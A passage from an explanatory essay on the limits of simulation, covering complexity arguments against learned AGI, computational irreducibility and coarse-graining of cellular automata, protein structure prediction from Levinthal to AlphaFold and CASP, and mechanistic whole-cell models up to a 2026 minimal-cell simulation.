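3. Test the program it produces on new questions, and repeat the whole procedure several times.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss, the answer is "perfect". If not, the answer is "chance".
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which nobody can do, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

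They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a person only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly making and joining all the pieces would itself be a fast way to make the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. A method that learns human behaviour only has to work on examples of human behaviour. The puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for both sources, but a method could succeed on one and fail on the other. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, chess players follow the rules, and people write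 mostly grammatical sentences.

Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being about people, so Guerzhoy tests it by replacing them with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell whether an image is darker or brighter than mid-grey.

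This seems right, and it means the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything a computer could generate, which computer scientists had believed for decades. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and says nobody has proved that either. Anyone repairing the proof would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. They would also have to account for the fact that every learning method suits some kinds of data better than others, as certain networks suit photographs. Finding some behaviour that no machine could learn would not be enough, because other people might be unable to learn it too. For example, neither a machine nor another person can predict a message that someone has scrambled with a secret random key.

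The proof would have limits even without this mistake. It concerns what happens as descriptions of situations get longer without end, and does not establish a length at which learning must fail. It is also about imitating people, which general AI does not have to do.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If no efficient process could produce such creatures, then either the usual belief about NP is wrong or something astronomically unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence as such is intractable to produce. It is less effective against Van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, which an engineer does not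 have.

Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggests that similar complexity barriers might also prevent neuroscientists from explaining behaviour in terms of brain measurements. Someone running a complete emulation could produce the behaviour without that explanation, but would need it if the emulation behaved wrongly, which is the situation Byrnes worries about.

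### Processes that nobody can fast-forward

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, has argued since the 1980s that many natural processes are computationally irreducible. Nobody can find the state of such a process after a million steps faster than by working through every step. He thinks this is why complex systems seem hard to understand. Unlike chaos, irreducibility limits prediction even when the starting state is known exactly.

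Wolfram based the idea largely on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours, and a fixed rule determines its new value. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. A rule's number comes from reading its eight results as a binary number. These are the results for two of them:

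| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rule 128 is very simple, since a cell stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. Rule 146 differs from it in just two places, but it produces patterns that look random, and it may be irreducible.

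Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that people rarely want every detail of the future. They looked for ways to coarse-grain an automaton, that is, to replace many small variables with a few large ones that still predict what matters. They test a simpler automaton by comparing two procedures. The first runs the original automaton and then coarse-grains the result. The second coarse-grains the starting row and then runs the simpler automaton on it. If both give the same result from every possible starting row, the simpler automaton is a correct large-scale law for the original.

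Rule 146 passes this test with rule 128 as its large-scale law. Divide the row into blocks of three, and write 1 for a block of 111 and 0 for any other block. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of rule 128. In this example, every cell outside the part shown starts at 0:

| Steps of rule 146 | Cells, in blocks of three | Blurred row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
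| 1 | 000 111 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 101 011 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 001 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Rule 128 turns 01110 into 00100 in a single step, which matches the last line.

It always works, because three 1s in a row can only come from five. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only from the patterns 111, 100 and 001. Suppose three neighbouring cells all become 1. If the first cell's pattern was 100, the second's begins with 00 and must be 001, but then the third's begins with 01, which always gives 0. If the first cell's pattern was 001, the second's begins with 01, so the second cell becomes 0. The first cell's pattern was therefore 111, which means the other two were also 111. Going back another step, the five 1s came from seven, and those came from nine, which is three full blocks.

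With this shortcut, we can tell whether a block will be full after three million steps of rule 146 without running any of them. It will be full only if it started in the middle of an unbroken run of 2,000,001 full blocks. But the blurred row leaves out everything else, including all the random-looking patterns that made the rule interesting. If the starting row is random, one block in eight is full at first, but only about one in two million is full after nine steps. From then on, the shortcut correctly predicts 0 almost everywhere, which is useless to someone who wants to know about a particular cell.

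Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether the other 16 are impossible to coarse-grain for some deep reason or only need larger blocks than their computers could handle. Their result answers Wolfram less well than it seems to, because only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, has been proved irreducible, and the only simple large-scale law they found for it is trivial. Under rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so if each block of five cells is marked 1 for 01010 and 0 for anything else, every block after the start is marked 0. They also built an irreducible automaton with a more useful large-scale law, but only by attaching rule 128 to rule 110 and then ignoring the rule 110 part.

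So an irreducible process can have a simple law at a larger scale, but that law won't necessarily describe something people care about. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) argues that a predictive theory may depend on finding the right level of description. Air is a well-known example. *Prediction* (2010) describes the air in an office, where nobody can predict the path of a single molecule beyond a few collisions. Yet engineers can predict the pressure of a cubic metre of air, which holds about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, from its temperature and density with one short equation.

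Pressure is also emergent, since a single molecule has no pressure, and so is the fact that only long runs of 1s survive under rule 146. In both cases, emergence makes the shortcut possible. People who argue that emergence makes living things impossible to simulate often assume that it can only add difficulty.

Organisms probably allow some shortcuts of this kind and not others. The minimal-cell model ignored the atoms inside each protein and still gave reasonable lifetimes for messenger RNA. But living things can amplify small events. One mutation in one cell can start a tumour, and a model that tracks only the average state of a tissue would miss it. A modeller can use averages to predict how a liver will clear a drug from the blood, but may need to simulate individual cells to predict cancer in the same liver.

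A simulation can still run every step when no shortcut exists, so irreducibility rules out only faster ways to predict the outcome. But running every step can take a long time. If a model of a worm ran as slowly compared with a real worm as the spatial model of the minimal cell runs compared with a real cell, simulating the worm's three-week life would take well over a year.

General AI does not have to predict irreducible processes, since people cannot predict them either. Training an AI system may itself be irreducible. Nobody knows how to get the final parameters of a large language model without training it, so companies run the training, which usually takes weeks or months. Irreducibility would be a much more serious obstacle if engineers had to repeat evolution to get intelligence, as Winfield assumed in his estimate of the energy required.

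## Protein structure prediction: what was solved and what was not

Protein folding is probably the best test so far of whether people can predict an emergent property without simulating the process that produces it. A cell makes each protein as a chain of amino acids, using 20 common kinds, and most chains then fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. No single amino acid has that shape, but their order usually determines it. Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed this more than 50 years ago, when they unfolded a protein in a test tube and it refolded by itself.

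Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it explains much of what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. It has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Measuring a protein's shape is expensive because researchers usually have to crystallise the protein and study how X-rays scatter off it.

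### Levinthal's paradox

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 amino acids and about 2,000 atoms. If the atoms could move freely, describing their positions would take 6,000 numbers. But chemical bonds hold most of them in fixed arrangements, which leaves about 450 angles that can change, 300 of them rotations along the chain. If each rotation can take only ten values, the chain has 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes. Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, and Levinthal thought they could try at most about 10<sup>8</sup> shapes in that time.

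The same problem arises with a much more cautious count. In *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) assume that each of 100 amino acids has only two possible positions and that the chain changes shape every picosecond (10<sup>−12</sup> seconds). Trying all 2<sup>100</sup> shapes would still take tens of billions of years.

People call this Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal himself suggested much of the answer. He thought that neighbouring amino acids quickly form local structures, which then guide the rest of the chain. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, used a simple model to show that an energy penalty of only a few kT (kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion) for locally unfavourable arrangements is enough to shorten the search to a realistic time.

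A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of 100 amino acids has one right position and one wrong one. Without a penalty, each is right half the time, so all 100 are right at once about one time in 10<sup>30</sup>. If the wrong position costs 2kT, the probability that a given amino acid is right becomes

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) ≈ 0.88

All 100 are then right about one time in 300,000. At one shape per picosecond, the search would take less than a microsecond.

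Real proteins usually take much longer, because their amino acids do not settle independently. Ivankov and Finkelstein estimate the folding time as

t ≈ τ e<sup>ΔG/RT</sup>

Here τ is the time one amino acid takes to join a growing structure, about 1 to 10 nanoseconds. ΔG is the height of the energy barrier between the unfolded and folded states, and RT is kT per mole. With τ at 10 nanoseconds, a barrier of 18 RT gives a folding time of about two-thirds of a second. The barrier would be far too high if the chain had to lose all its freedom to move before it gained any stability. Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that one part folds while the rest stays loose, so the chain gains stability as it folds, and that this keeps folding times reasonable for chains of up to about 500 amino acids.

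Anfinsen thought a protein ends up in its most stable shape, while Levinthal thought it might end up in one that was merely stable enough, depending on the route it took. If Levinthal was right, calculating the shape from physics might require following that route. Ivankov and Finkelstein side with Anfinsen, at least for small proteins, because a chain reaches the same shape whether a cell makes it, a chemist makes it, or it refolds in a test tube. A method that looks only for the final shape therefore has a chance of working.

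### Following every atom

Molecular dynamics takes the long way and computes the motion itself. The program stores the position and velocity of every atom in the protein, and usually in the water around it. A set of formulas called a force field gives the total energy E of any arrangement, from which the program calculates the force on each atom and so its acceleration:

m<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub> = −∇<sub>i</sub>E

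It then moves every atom a tiny distance and starts again. The steps have to be very short because, as *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods* explains, chemical bonds vibrate about 10<sup>14</sup> times a second, while most natural processes take microseconds to seconds. Simulating one millisecond with a typical step of 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds) takes 500 billion steps.

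D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton for these calculations. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* puts it at least ten times ahead of conventional computers. The table lists simulation times up to 2010, taken from *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* and *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. Anton did both 2010 runs. BPTI is a small protein from cattle.

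| Year | Protein | Amino acids | Time simulated | What the run covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | BPTI | 58 | 8.8 picoseconds | movements of the folded protein |
| 1998 | part of villin | 36 | 1 microsecond | an unfolded chain starting to fold |
| 2010 | FiP35 WW domain | 35 | 100 microseconds | folding from a fully extended chain |
| 2010 | BPTI | 58 | 1 millisecond | movements of the folded protein |

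A year later the same laboratory reported folding 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Many proteins are several times that size. A larger protein that takes a second to fold would need a simulation 1,000 times as long as Anton's one-millisecond run, with more atoms to simulate at every step.

The other limit is the accuracy of the force field, which more computing power would not improve. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* describes how researchers mostly fitted the numbers in these formulas to quantum calculations or to experiments on small molecules. A folded protein is only a few kilocalories per mole more stable than an unfolded one. This is a small difference between large energies, so small errors can add up to the wrong predicted shape. When molecular dynamics works, though, it shows the order in which parts of the protein fold and how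 long they take.

### How AlphaFold 2 skips the folding

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, gets most of its information from evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches and attracts a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, they repel, and the protein may stop working unless the other changes too. Over millions of years, related proteins in different species come to differ at both positions together. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

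The program uses this in five main steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in rows. It also looks for similar proteins whose shapes researchers have measured, which can serve as templates.
2. It makes a table of the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. For a protein of 150 amino acids, the table of pairs has 22,500 entries.
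3. A neural network updates both tables 48 times, using each to correct the other. It also compares amino acids in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
4. Another network treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece and shifts and turns the pieces into place. It then sets the angles of the side chains.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process, normally three times. It gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

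DeepMind trained its networks on measured protein shapes. None of the steps they take to predict a shape corresponds to a moment in real folding. During prediction, the loose pieces of the chain can pass through each other, which a real chain cannot do.

The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes how the biologist Martin Steinegger helped DeepMind add sequences from environmental samples, many from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Sequences are far cheaper to collect than structures, and adding them let AlphaFold learn more about evolution without a larger archive of known structures.

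### The blind tests

The evidence that this works comes mainly from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have nearly finished measuring a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence. Groups submit predicted structures before the measured one is public, so they can't tune their methods to match it. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

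The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

A prediction with 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% at the four distances scores 85.

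The first AlphaFold won the CASP structure prediction contest in 2018. *The Scientist* puts the accuracy of systems of that time, including the first AlphaFold, at up to 60%, and that of AlphaFold 2 at almost 90%. These figures are rough, but the CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report a similar result in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). The median score for the best prediction of each target passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered. They consider the problem largely solved for single proteins. AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with another researcher.

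Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found that no group stood out and that most of the best ones used AlphaFold 2 in some way. In 2024 the top scores hardly moved, probably because the experimental measurements are not exact enough for better predictions to score higher. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that groups did not miss the overall fold of any target. Some predictions were good enough that an assessor used them to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

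Large proteins are still hard to predict. In the 2024 test, 21 of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins had no prediction that reached a score of 90, and only three of those 21 came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

Many proteins work only as part of a complex of several chains. The score for predicted complexes combines the share of real contacts between chains that a prediction includes with the share of its predicted contacts that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Accuracy rose sharply in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold to complexes, and the average score reached about 0.8 in 2024. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

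### AlphaFold 3 and the latest round

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step towards a likely arrangement. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found it only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. It did best at placing small molecules on proteins, where it beat every group that took part. Its median error there was just over 1 ångström. They suggest that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would need about that accuracy, so roughly half its predictions were good enough. The test was fairly easy, because the archive already held similar compounds and proteins.

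DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained parameters confidential and still restricts their use. Drug companies that did not want to depend on Google have helped pay for an open alternative, OpenFold. DeepMind and its partners have added almost two million predicted complexes to AlphaFold's public database.

The most recent round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. The organisers wrote in *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (CASP, 2026) that the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau", and they chose targets where learned models had done badly. Mao and Yang report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes with antibodies. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs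 several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best candidate. The news came from the Tianjin centre and gives rankings without scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

### What a correct shape leaves out

AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, but not how long the chain takes to fold or which shapes it passes through on the way.

Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work. In 2024, CASP had ten targets with more than one distinct shape, and the assessors counted five of them as partial successes. Only one prediction came reasonably close to a shape that nobody had seen before, though the archive held distant relatives of that protein in a similar state.

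Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Biologists call them disordered, and some do important work. AlphaFold still gives every atom a position, so its predicted structure for a disordered stretch can be misleading, although a low confidence score is often a useful warning.

Several recent models try to predict the many shapes a protein can take. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, learned from measured structures, stability measurements and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics. Those slow simulations supplied much of its training data. Microsoft reports that BioEmu can generate thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor and estimate the energy differences between them to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At body temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of one shape to another about fivefold. BioEmu produces its shapes in no particular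 order, so it does not show how a protein gets from one to another.

The effects of mutations are hard to predict for a related reason. Changing one amino acid hardly alters the family of related sequences that AlphaFold works from, so the predicted shape may hardly change either. But in the cell, the same mutation might stop the protein from folding, since the folded state is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one. Levinthal described mutants of a bacterial enzyme that became active only if they formed below 37°C. Once formed, they were stable up to 90°C, so a correct picture of the finished enzyme would not have revealed the problem. Still, in 2022, several groups correctly predicted a rearrangement caused by a single mutation, although nobody had seen that shape before.

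Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to predict how strongly a drug binds to it. CASP tested this in 2024 by asking groups to rank compounds by binding strength. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.42. This measure is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% from guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the measured structures for a second attempt.

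### What made the problem tractable

AlphaFold 2's developers had a large public archive of measured protein structures, an evolutionary record for most proteins, and a widely accepted score for judging predictions. Later CASP results give some idea of what happens when one of these is missing.

RNA also folds, but far fewer of its structures have been archived. The Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit structures, released 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, whereas AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures. CASP set 42 RNA targets that year. Learned models did no better than traditional methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless the archive held a related structure. For one molecule, the closest prediction included most of the ordinary pairings between RNA's building blocks but none of the six unusual ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of examples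 is the more likely cause of the poor predictions, though they accept that RNA may be inherently harder to predict.

Extra data seem to help. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in Nature, says that drug companies trained a version of OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and that it did much better than models trained only on public structures.

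How an antibody attaches to a virus is harder to predict because there is no evolutionary record to draw on. The body can make a new antibody within weeks, so the two have no long shared history in which their contacts could change together. In 2024, predictions were poor for three of the eight targets in which antibodies or similar molecules attach to another protein. The group that did best combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method for fitting molecules together. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that a newer model, NovaAtom-Lite, succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, against 47% for AlphaFold 3. Those figures come from the model's developer, so they need independent confirmation.

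General-purpose AI systems also depend on these records. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on predicting the structures of CASP's 2024 targets without specialised neural networks. The best agent averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Even with the databases, agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when their search found no template. Physics-based energy scores barely beat guessing at picking the better of an agent's two attempts. The paper concludes that people have underestimated the agents, which may be fair, but the agents did not replace a specialised program like AlphaFold 3.

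Predictions are harder to score clearly when they cover a collection of shapes. In the 2024 CASP, groups predicted the range of shapes of a six-amino-acid linker in a bacterial protein. Each group could submit up to 1,000 shapes, which the assessors compared with two kinds of measurement. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best matched one kind did not rank highly on the other. For some targets, a prediction that looks wrong may be a real shape that no one has observed yet.

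Cells meet these conditions only in part. Large collections of cell measurements exist, but few track the same cell over time. Biologists have genomes from a huge number of species, and genes that appear and disappear together often work together, but biologists can learn little from these patterns about how fast any reaction runs. The score may be the hardest to supply. A small, stable protein has nearly the same shape in every laboratory, whereas the right answer for a cell depends on its surroundings, its history and what the modeller wants to know.

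### Two readings of the result

One reading is that machine learning made protein shapes predictable despite the complexity of folding. In 2010, PZ Myers could still point out to Kurzweil that nobody had solved protein folding. Ten years later, a program could predict the shapes of most single proteins without tracking the chain as it folds or explaining the physics. This is good evidence against the claim that the only way to obtain an emergent property is to simulate every step. Successful predictions of protein complexes in 2022 suggest that the earlier result was not a fluke confined to single chains.

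The other reading is that AlphaFold solved a single, unusually well-posed problem. A protein's sequence determines its structure, the structure hardly changes, and evolution had already tested a vast number of variations. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* also suggests it is more likely that real proteins avoid the worst cases than that AlphaFold has shown NP-hard problems to be easy.

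The evidence fits the narrower reading better for now, though the limit is mostly a lack of suitable data. RNA structures may become predictable once the archive is larger, and there is no sign that RNA folding is more emergent than protein folding. But in the binding test, CASP gave modellers the correct structures and they still could not predict binding strengths well. A mechanistic model of a cell requires those strengths, as well as reaction rates, so progress on predicting shapes may not carry over to whole cells.

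## Mechanistic models of whole cells

A whole-cell model is a mechanistic model meant to include all of a cell's genes and main processes. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes the aim as computing how the state of an entire cell changes over time from the chemical and physical interactions inside the cell and with its surroundings.

### How modellers build one

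Modellers start by listing the cell's parts. They identify the RNA molecules and proteins from the genome, and set each protein's starting copy number from measurements on real cells. They add small molecules such as sugars, and sometimes the positions of large structures seen under a microscope.

Next they write down what each part does and how fast. Most reactions in a cell depend on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. A common formula for the number of reactions per second is

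v = k<sub>cat</sub> E [S] / (K<sub>M</sub> + [S])

Here E is the number of copies of the enzyme and [S] is the concentration of the substance it acts on. The constant k<sub>cat</sub> is the most reactions one copy can carry out in a second, and K<sub>M</sub> is the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its maximum speed. If a cell has 200 copies of an enzyme, k<sub>cat</sub> is 100 per second and [S] equals K<sub>M</sub>, the cell carries out 10,000 reactions a second. Every reaction of this kind needs its own k<sub>cat</sub> and K<sub>M</sub>.

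The modellers then choose a mathematical method for each process. *Virtual cells*, a review of the field, gives the general form of the simplest one:

dx/dt = f(x, θ, u, t)

The state x lists the amount of each substance, θ contains the rate constants, u is anything the experimenter changes from outside, and t is time. This works well for a sugar with a million copies, whose amount changes smoothly, but badly for a messenger RNA with one or two copies, because a cell cannot contain 0.3 of a molecule. For scarce molecules, the program draws random numbers to decide when each reaction happens. If position also matters, it divides the cell into small cubes and moves molecules from one cube to the next.

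When the constants are missing, modellers can use flux balance analysis. They assume that the cell makes each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it up, and look for the set of reaction speeds that gives the fastest growth. This method needs far fewer constants, but it assumes that the cell grows as fast as it can, and it does not give concentrations.

Finally, the modellers make the methods exchange results after each short step of simulated time. For example, the metabolism program passes on how many DNA building blocks the cell has made, and the DNA-copying program uses some and passes back what is left. The steps have to be short enough that nothing important changes between exchanges.

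### *Mycoplasma genitalium* and *E. coli*

In *A whole-cell computational model predicts phenotype from genotype* (2012), Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects people and has 525 genes. A later review, *Emerging whole-cell modeling principles and methods* (2017), calls theirs the first model to represent the function of every characterised gene in an organism. The simulation combined 28 submodels, which ran separately for one second of cell time and then shared their results. The team built in more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications.

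Karr and colleagues switched off each gene in their model in turn, and for 79% of the genes the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without it. A year later, the same group compared the growth of simulated and real bacteria that each lacked one gene. They used some of the differences to infer new values for rate constants, which laboratory measurements then supported.

*E. coli* has about nine times as many genes. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) modelled 1,214 of them, about a quarter of the total, using over 19,000 parameter values, so the model is not yet a whole-cell model in the strict sense. The team used it mainly to test whether decades of published measurements could all be true of the same cell, and some could not. The simulated cell could not grow as fast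 as real *E. coli* when its ribosomes, which make proteins, and the enzymes that copy genes into RNA worked at their measured rates. The model correctly predicted how long some proteins last, which the team checked with new experiments.

In 2023, Heejo Choi and Markus Covert found a similar conflict with a later version of the model. Before a ribosome can use an amino acid, an enzyme must attach it to a carrier molecule called a transfer RNA. When Choi and Covert ran the model with the speeds measured for these enzymes in test tubes, the simulated cell could not make proteins fast enough to grow normally. The enzymes must work several times faster in the living cell, so even a measured rate constant can be wrong for a model. Covert's group has also run many copies of the model together as a colony, according to *The Race for the Digital Twin*, a blog survey of the field.

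### The minimal cell in 2022

JCVI-syn3A avoids some of these problems because it has so few genes. But Thornburg and colleagues still had to take most of the rate constants for their 2022 model of it from experiments on related organisms. Nobody had measured absolute concentrations of the small molecules in JCVI-syn3A either, so they estimated most of the starting concentrations by scaling figures from *E. coli*.

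The modelers also changed some of other researchers' measured protein counts. They raised one enzyme that breaks down sugar from 227 copies to 775, because the lower figure fit poorly with the known chemistry of the reaction and *E. coli* has more of the enzyme. They also raised two enzymes that make membrane lipids, which had limited the growth of the simulated membrane. This change is reasonable, because the usual method of counting proteins tends to miss membrane proteins like these. But the membrane's growth determines when the simulated cell divides, so the model's doubling time depends partly on such choices.

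The well-stirred version of Thornburg and colleagues' JCVI-syn3A model, which ignores where molecules are, could run for a full cell cycle. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 starved. The cell uses one molecule of a substance called PEP to bring in each glucose molecule, and it makes two PEP from each glucose. Other reactions use PEP to make building blocks for DNA and RNA. If they take more than half of it, the cell brings in less and less glucose until it stops. When Thornburg and colleagues restored to the model an enzyme that the designers of the minimal genome had removed, which lets the cell process glucose without PEP, the starving cells recovered. As of 2022, nobody had tried this in living cells, so it was unclear whether real JCVI-syn3A cells also starve this way or the model's rates were wrong.

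The other cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, compared with a measured doubling time of 105 minutes. The model had no mechanism for pinching the cell in two and assumed that division began once the volume had doubled. The spatial version covered only the first 20 minutes, before much growth or DNA copying takes place.

### The 2026 simulation

The same laboratory at the University of Illinois published a spatial model of the complete cell cycle in March 2026. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates JCVI-syn3A as it copies its DNA, grows and divides. The model includes all 493 genes. According to Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, the team used smooth equations for metabolism and random events for copying genes into RNA. Protein-making and RNA breakdown are simulated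 on a three-dimensional grid, and a separate physics program moves the chromosome, represented as a chain of beads of ten base pairs each.

The team simulated 50 cells. Each run took four to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports a total of 15,000 GPU-hours. The team gave the chromosome its own processor because simulating its replication had nearly doubled the length of each run. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one on average.

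How impressive this is depends on which numbers the team put into the model and which the model produced. The table separates the two as far as the published accounts allow.

| Measurement | How the team used it |
|---|---|
| Speed of DNA copying, 100 base pairs a second | set in advance, from experiments on a related *Mycoplasma* |
| Changes in cell shape, from fluorescence images | constrained the growth of the membrane |
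| Division into two equal cells | guided the simulations, and also served as a check |
| Doubling time of 105 minutes | compared with the result, which was within about 2 minutes |
| Ratio of the start of the chromosome to its end, about 1.2 | compared with the result, 1.28 |
| Lifetimes of messenger RNA, protein distributions, number of ribosomes | compared with the results, which agreed |
| Differences between the two daughter cells | predicted |

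The chromosome ratio is a good example of a result that looks more independent than it is. A cell starts copying its circular chromosome at one point, the origin, and finishes on the opposite side, at the terminus. In between, it has two origins and only one terminus. Copying starts at 5 minutes in the model and ends by 50. Averaged over a 105-minute cycle, a cell therefore has

(5 × 1 + 100 × 2) / 105 ≈ 1.95 origins

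(50 × 1 + 55 × 2) / 105 ≈ 1.52 termini

and 1.95 / 1.52 is 1.28. (A growing culture has more young cells than old ones. Allowing for this raises the ratio to about 1.35.) Two copying machines working at 100 base pairs a second need about 45 minutes for 543,000 base pairs, so the length of this stage comes almost directly from a number that the team put in. They let the copying slow down when building blocks run short, but it evidently did not slow down much.

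The measured ratio has also changed. In 2022 Thornburg and colleagues reported more than three origins for every terminus in growing cells, and their model at the time could not produce a ratio above two. The newer figure of about 1.2 was measured by a different method, DNA sequencing, and in cells at a somewhat later stage of growth, which may account for part of the difference. The better agreement in 2026 is therefore partly due to the new measurement.

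*The Race for the Digital Twin* overstates the result when it says the simulation shows that a model can predict a cell's behaviour "from first principles". The copying speed came from an experiment, and the team repeatedly refined the simulations against measurements. But the team did not set the doubling time directly. The model calculated it from the rate at which the simulated cell makes lipids and membrane proteins, which depends on thousands of other reactions.

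The predictions about daughter cells are harder to dismiss as the result of fitting the model to data. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that molecules divided between the daughters almost as if a coin toss had decided where each one went. If a protein has 100 copies, each daughter will usually get between 40 and 60. If it has four copies, there is a one-in-eight chance that one daughter gets none. Genetically identical cells could therefore start with different proteins, and biologists could test this by measuring individual cells.

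The model also leaves a lot out. It has no polysomes, which are groups of ribosomes reading the same messenger RNA at once, so it produces too little of some large proteins. It has no detailed mechanism for the ring of proteins that pinches the cell in two. The team had to add an artificial force to push the two copies of the chromosome apart. The model does not follow individual atoms, and its grid resolves positions only to 10 nanometres, which is wider than a typical protein.

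### Genes nobody understands

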